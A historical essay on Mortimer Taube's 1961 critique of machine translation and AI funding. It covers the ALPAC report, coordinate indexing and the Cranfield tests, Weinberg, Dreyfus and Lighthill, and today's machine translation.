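By the early 1960s the sponsors wanted outside advice. At their request, the National Academy of Sciences formed ALPAC in April 1964, chaired by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Its members included Oettinger, whose university had received more than $1 million from the National Science Foundation for machine translation research, so the committee was not simply a group of outsiders seeking cuts.

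ALPAC put government spending on machine translation and closely related work at $19,806,696, including $19,000 from the National Science Foundation for ALPAC itself. It left transfers between agencies out of the foundation's total. The committee also found that much of the support had been given for practical reasons. This bears on Taube's criticism of the funding because it means that sponsors had mostly been paying in order to get a working system.

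When the Georgetown project tried to produce useful translations in 1962, after eight years of work, it had to resort to post-editing. The post-edited translations cost more than ordinary translation and took slightly longer. In a separate study, people who read raw machine translations of physics texts were 21 percent slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. Post-editing narrowed these gaps to 11 and 13 percent. ALPAC observed that the machine output of 1964 was harder to read than that of the 1954 demonstration, which had used much easier sentences.

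The committee also found little need for machine translation. The government's Joint Publications Research Service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month. It charged $16 per thousand English words, while the Air Force's post-edited machine translation cost about $36 per thousand Russian words, not counting overhead or equipment. An English translation usually has more words than the Russian original, but this difference is far too small to explain the difference in price.

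ALPAC concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It did not rule out sudden success but thought it very unlikely. It recommended funding better human translation, including machine aids, and computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. It said agencies should support computational linguistics as a science, without expecting practical translations from it. Pierce estimated that this research would cost $2.5 to $3 million a year, more than the agencies had spent in an average year over the previous decade.

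Some of ALPAC's evidence was weaker than its conclusions. ALPAC wrote that post-editing took as long as translating, but the results of its own trial with 23 translators varied from person to person. The fastest translator fell from 19.5 words a minute to 9.2 when post-editing, while one of the slowest rose from 5.4 to 10.9. Almost half worked faster as post-editors. The finding that there was no shortage of translators also applied only to the United States, where scientists could already read most of the world's physics in English. ALPAC itself described the European Coal and Steel Community, which had to translate between four official languages. Hutchins records that critics called the report narrow and short-sighted. The Air Force kept its system in daily operation into the 1970s, according to Kay (1973).

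In a letter printed at the front of the report, Harvey Brooks, who chaired the academy's committee on science policy, passed on the fear that agencies would read the report in isolation and end their support for computational linguistics as well as machine translation. Most of the money for machine translation did disappear. But Martin Kay, a computational linguist, still worried in 1973 that some government agencies had a weakness for proposals from the field's "lunatic fringe". If he was right, gullible sponsors were as much of a problem as researchers who promised too much.

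The ALPAC report supports Taube's complaint that results had fallen short of promises, but there is no sign that it drew on his work. Its main text does not name him, and it bases its case on prices, delays, demand and reading tests, without discussing whether language can be formalized. It does use Bar-Hillel's term "fully automatic high-quality" translation, and it quotes Yngve's view that adequate translation would have to wait until a machine could "understand" the text.

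### Machine translation today

Computers now translate whole documents between widely used languages into fluent prose, often good enough to use without editing. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, easily handle Bar-Hillel's sentence about the pen. They learn from enormous amounts of text how people use words in different circumstances, so nobody has to write the encyclopedia he thought a machine would need.

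Professional translators still see limits in machine translation. Chechelnitsky, Gururaja and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI*, interviewed 19 of them in January and February 2026. They tended to favor the new tools, but only when used by a trained translator who could catch the errors. Legal and medical translators were most concerned with literal accuracy, while one who worked on advertising and news said that a text about meditation "has to be meditative". Nineteen interviews cannot establish an error rate, and translators have a stake in the answer. But their concern about errors is much like Oettinger's in 1960, and it matters more now that the English is always smooth. The researchers also cite a British survey in which 36 percent of translators reported losing work to AI, which suggests that many clients are satisfied with machine translation.

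If Taube's claim about limits was a prediction about output, it has proved wrong for most everyday and technical prose, including the Russian scientific papers that the agencies wanted translated in 1960. It is still debatable for literature and for documents in which a single error could have serious consequences. Good translations do not refute the claim if it was about process, because they do not show that a machine understands a toy box as a child does.

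Today's systems are much less relevant to the criticism of the funding, which depends on what researchers had reason to believe at the time. Nobody at Georgetown in 1960 had a method like today's, or the computers and text to run it on, so Bar-Hillel was right to see a promise of high-quality translation within a few years as poorly founded. The later success does show that what the agencies paid for was possible. Research on machine translation also led to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as Chechelnitsky and colleagues point out. But that happened in 2017, so no one at the hearings could have used it to justify the funding.

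## What Taube wanted instead, and who took up his criticism

Taube argued from formalization that a machine can take over only the steps that someone has turned into exact rules. If so, a sponsor can pay for machines that do those steps and leave the rest to people. Taube gave about a quarter of his book to relations between people and machines, including the chapter *Man-Machine Relations in Defense Systems*. The clearest example of the arrangement he favored, though, is the retrieval method his own company sold.

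### How coordinate indexing works

Taube introduced coordinate indexing in 1951 under the name Uniterm, from "unit" and "term". An indexer gives each new report a number, picks out a few important words, and writes the number on the card for each word. Suppose a library has these three cards:

| Term card | Report numbers |
|---|---|
| air | 112, 247, 305, 418, 592 |
| ducts | 163, 247, 418, 592 |
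| icing | 88, 247, 321, 592 |

An engineer who wants reports on ice in air ducts pulls out all three. The "air" and "ducts" cards share 247, 418 and 592. Only 247 and 592 are also on the "icing" card, so those are the reports to read. In the notation of sets:

air ∩ ducts ∩ icing = {247, 592}

Each card has ten columns, one for each final digit, so the engineer can look for 247 in column 7 of every card without reading the whole list.

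The engineer can combine the terms in any order, whereas a traditional catalog fixes its headings in advance. But the cards record which words apply to a report, not how the words are related, so a search for "United States", "Canada" and "exports" finds reports on Canadian exports to the United States as well as American exports to Canada. The National Security Agency, which tried the method on a collection of 70,000 works, found that such mix-ups were not a serious problem and fixed the few it met with an extra card for one direction of trade. Synonyms were also a difficulty, because one indexer may write "ducts" and another "intakes", so someone has to go through the terms and add cross-references.

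Matching numbers takes no knowledge of ice or aircraft, so a machine can do it. Documentation Inc. and IBM developed a machine called COMAC for this purpose. The user punched the search terms into a card, and COMAC compared the lists and produced a card with the numbers the lists had in common. A person still had to choose the terms and judge whether the reports were useful. ALPAC later recommended a similar division of labor for translation, with machine aids for human translators.

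The method does not necessarily contradict Taube's philosophy of meaning, though it may seem to. In a passage that Bardi quotes from the chapter on meaning as a continuum, Taube argues that the meaning of the sentence "this stone is grey" includes a background of everything the stone is not. He concluded that experience is "primarily aesthetic, an affair of feeling and not logic". Three words on three cards leave out nearly all of that background, but Taube's objection was to treating an abstraction as the whole of reality, and nobody mistakes the words "air", "ducts" and "icing" for the report itself.

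A more serious problem is where Taube drew the line between the machine's work and the person's. His argument implies that indexing cannot be mechanized, since an indexer has to understand what a report is about. Yet the National Security Agency found that its librarians could index a report well without understanding it, usually by taking terms from the title or obviously important words from the text. A machine can almost do work that requires so little understanding, and today's search engines do index pages automatically, word by word. Taube was right that a machine could match the cards, but he underestimated how much of the remaining work people could turn into rules.

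### The Cranfield tests

Coordinate indexing was also tested in a way that few translation projects of the time were. An early comparison, on reports held by the Armed Services Technical Information Agency, failed because the experts on the two sides could not agree which reports were relevant. Each side rejected more than 30 percent of the results. Cyril Cleverdon, the librarian of the College of Aeronautics at Cranfield in England, then got funding from the National Science Foundation for a larger test.

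Cleverdon had specialists index the same 18,000 aeronautical documents by four methods. Some of the authors wrote questions that their own papers should answer, and a search succeeded if it found the right paper. In the results he published in 1962, Uniterm succeeded 82 percent of the time and an alphabetical subject catalog 81.5 percent. The Universal Decimal Classification, an elaborate numbered scheme, succeeded 75.6 percent of the time, and a faceted classification, which builds subjects by combining categories, 73.8 percent.

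Uniterm's lead over the subject catalog is too small to matter. The faceted system went from last place to first when Cleverdon's team rearranged its cards and ran the searches again, so the layout of an index evidently mattered more than the theory behind it. The scoring was also narrow, because Cleverdon counted only one paper as a success, while an engineer who asks about landing gear may be happy with any of a dozen. The figures do support the modest but practical conclusion that a simple list of words could work about as well as a complicated classification that took much more effort to build.

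A good index still met only part of what scientists needed. In September 1962 *College & Research Libraries* printed its review of Taube's book in the same issue as *Where Facts Are*, a review of Melvin Voigt's study of how scientists look for information. Voigt had interviewed about 225 scientists in Scandinavia. They relied heavily on talking and writing to one another to keep up with new work, and used indexes mainly when they wanted everything on a subject. Voigt thought improving the sources scientists used to keep up was more important than perfecting machines for exhaustive searches. A sponsor could have raised the same objection to Taube's own products.

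### Taube's own interest

Documentation Inc. depended heavily on the government. It produced a series of studies for the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, including two on retrieval systems in 1957 and an April 1961 report on experiments with the COMAC machine, issued the same year as Taube's book. It also ran NASA's information center, and its staff grew to more than 700. The Air Force was also by far the largest sponsor of machine translation. If it had cut that research, Taube would have been better placed than most people to ask for the money, though he would not automatically have received it.

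There are other reasons for caution. Taube had attacked the competition before while offering something to replace it. When he introduced coordinate indexing, he made serious charges against traditional indexes, and librarians were still debating those charges in 1962. Librarians, who were among his natural customers, could also take his book as reassurance that computers would not replace them.

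Taube also had financial reasons not to criticize this research. Documentation Inc. had carried out or proposed work on automatic dictionaries and nerve nets, so he could have profited from the enthusiasm he attacked. He also took some risk as a contractor by publicly ridiculing projects that his best customer was paying for.

Taube's financial stake is a good reason to check his claims, but not to dismiss them. Bar-Hillel and ALPAC did check the research on machine translation, apparently without drawing on Taube. His argument from formalization doesn't depend on his honesty either, since anyone can examine its premises. Disqualifying witnesses for having a financial stake would also have excluded nearly everyone who testified to Congress in favor of machine translation in 1960.

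### Weinberg and the choice between sciences

Taube's wish for critics of science had an influential supporter in Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a federal nuclear research center in Tennessee. In *Criteria for Scientific Choice*, Weinberg (1963) asked how a government should choose between whole fields of research. Federal spending on research and development had grown from $1.6 billion in 1950 to $14 billion in 1962, and he expected that society would eventually have to set a limit. The essay first appeared in the British journal *Minerva*, and *Physics Today* reprinted it for American physicists in March 1964.

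The government mostly took advice from panels of specialists. Weinberg thought these panels were good at judging whether a project was competent but bad at judging whether it was worth doing, because their members shared the enthusiasms of their field. On a typical panel, he wrote, "judge, jury, plaintiff, and defendant are usually one and the same". Journals had a similar weakness, since referees in a narrow field tend to accept the same unstated assumptions as the people they review. He proposed adding scientists from neighboring fields to every panel.

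Here Weinberg cited Taube, who held that a somewhat detached critic could usefully judge a whole field. According to Weinberg, Taube had even called the nonnumerical uses of computers fraudulent. Weinberg did not find Taube's case convincing for uses such as language translation, but he sympathized with Taube's aims because science was taking so much public money. Weinberg was right not to endorse the charge of fraud, since several researchers had told Congress plainly what their programs could not do.

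Weinberg divided his criteria into two groups. Specialists can judge whether a field is ready for rapid progress and whether its people are competent. Outsiders should help judge whether the work serves a worthwhile technology, contributes to neighboring sciences, or benefits society. He gave molecular biology an A+ for its value to other sciences and rated high-energy physics poorly on every criterion in the second group. He gave high marks to nuclear energy, his own field, and admitted he was "not unbiased" about it.

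Weinberg did not grade machine translation, but his scheme helps show where people disagreed about it. Few doubted that cheap translations of Soviet science would be useful, but some doubted that the field was ready. Weinberg left that judgment to experts who knew the field intimately, and Taube complained that such experts had misjudged it. An outsider needs detailed evidence from inside the field to make that complaint convincing, and the best such evidence in 1961 came from Bar-Hillel.

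The amount of spending matters too. Weinberg accepted public support for competent, timely research with no outside merit, as long as it stayed small. In fiscal 1960 the five agencies spent $2.1 million on machine translation, about one dollar in every 4,000 of the $9 billion that the government spent on research and development. The field was small by that measure. The $18,700 that MIT received in 1954 is much easier to defend than the $15 million a year that Dostert wanted for his academy.

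### Dreyfus and Lighthill

Hubert Dreyfus became a far better-known critic than Taube. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), written for RAND, he argued that work on games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition had begun with quick successes and then stalled. Researchers who took the early results as steps toward human intelligence, he wrote, were like a man who climbs a tree and reports progress toward the moon. He developed the argument at book length in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Like Taube, he compared the field to alchemy, denied that rules could capture the way people use context, and preferred cooperation between people and computers. But Taube relied more on the limits of formal logic, while Dreyfus drew on philosophers such as Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who stressed the role of the body and everyday practice in understanding.

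James Lighthill, a British applied mathematician, came closer to Taube's criticism of the funding. The Science Research Council, which paid for much of Britain's university research, asked him to assess artificial intelligence and published his report in 1973. He approved of practical automation and of computer models that helped scientists study the brain. He was scathing about the work meant to link the two, especially on general-purpose robots, and wrote that no discoveries in the field had produced "the major impact that was then promised". His main technical reason was the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities a program must search grows enormously as a problem gets larger. This is a better argument than Taube's about 10<sup>120</sup> chess instructions, because it applies to methods that researchers were using. Britain then cut its support for the field sharply.

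It is unclear whether Taube influenced Dreyfus or Lighthill. Garvey describes *Computers and Common Sense* as "mostly forgotten", and both critics could have reached their conclusions without it. Dreyfus was a philosopher who had studied the programs himself, and a public body had asked Lighthill, an outsider, to judge the field. Lighthill's report was in effect the kind of outside criticism that Taube and Weinberg had called for, and the researchers it criticized complained that he did not understand their subject.

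### Two recent readings

Garvey wants to restore Taube to the history of AI criticism. He thinks much of what Taube wrote is still relevant despite the technical changes since 1961, and that today's critics and researchers could learn from a man who knew information processing as a practitioner. His argument is persuasive for what Taube wrote about names and promises. Taube's question about the General Problem Solver, whether a program does what its name suggests, is still worth asking. The argument is less persuasive for Taube's claim about limits, which the performance of later machines has shown to be false wherever he meant it as a prediction about output.

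Bardi goes further and presents Taube as a critic of science in general and a forerunner of responsible innovation, the movement to weigh the social effects of research before and during the work. The first claim is well supported, since Taube's remarks on alchemy, the prestige of the word "scientist" and the need for critics are plainly about more than computers.

The second half has less support. Bardi writes that Taube raised the same concerns that now surround privacy, biased algorithms and public trust, but quotes nothing from the book about any of them. He also says Taube warned that research money could be misdirected as it had been in space exploration during the Cold War, again without giving a page number. The comparison would have been awkward for Taube, whose company worked for NASA. The passages Bardi quotes are about evidence, prestige and meaning. Extending them to the social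 effects of technology is reasonable, but it is Bardi's interpretation.

Bardi's account of Weinberg is also incomplete. Bardi says Weinberg saw that Taube's critique was relevant to AI and agreed that science needs the kind of criticism the arts receive. But Weinberg supported the idea of science having critics more than he supported Taube's own criticism, and Bardi leaves out that he found Taube unconvincing on translation, the field where Taube had the most evidence for his criticism of public spending.

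### Exaggeration and private money

Researchers can now measure some exaggerated expectations directly. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) gave 16 programmers 246 tasks on software projects they knew well and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI tools. The programmers expected the tools to cut their time by 24 percent. Afterward they believed they had saved 20 percent, but the tools had made them take 19 percent longer. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, so the result is weak evidence of how much time they save now. But it shows that people can sincerely overrate a machine they have just used, which fits Bar-Hillel's suspicion that the translation researchers had fooled themselves.

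Private companies and investors now pay for most work on the most advanced AI systems, so Taube's funding charge no longer applies to that work in its original form. Investors who doubt a company's promises can keep their money, an option taxpayers did not have with translation research in 1960. But Weinberg objected to spending on high-energy physics chiefly because it drew brilliant people away from fields that would have done more for everyone else, and a private laboratory can do that as easily as a public one.
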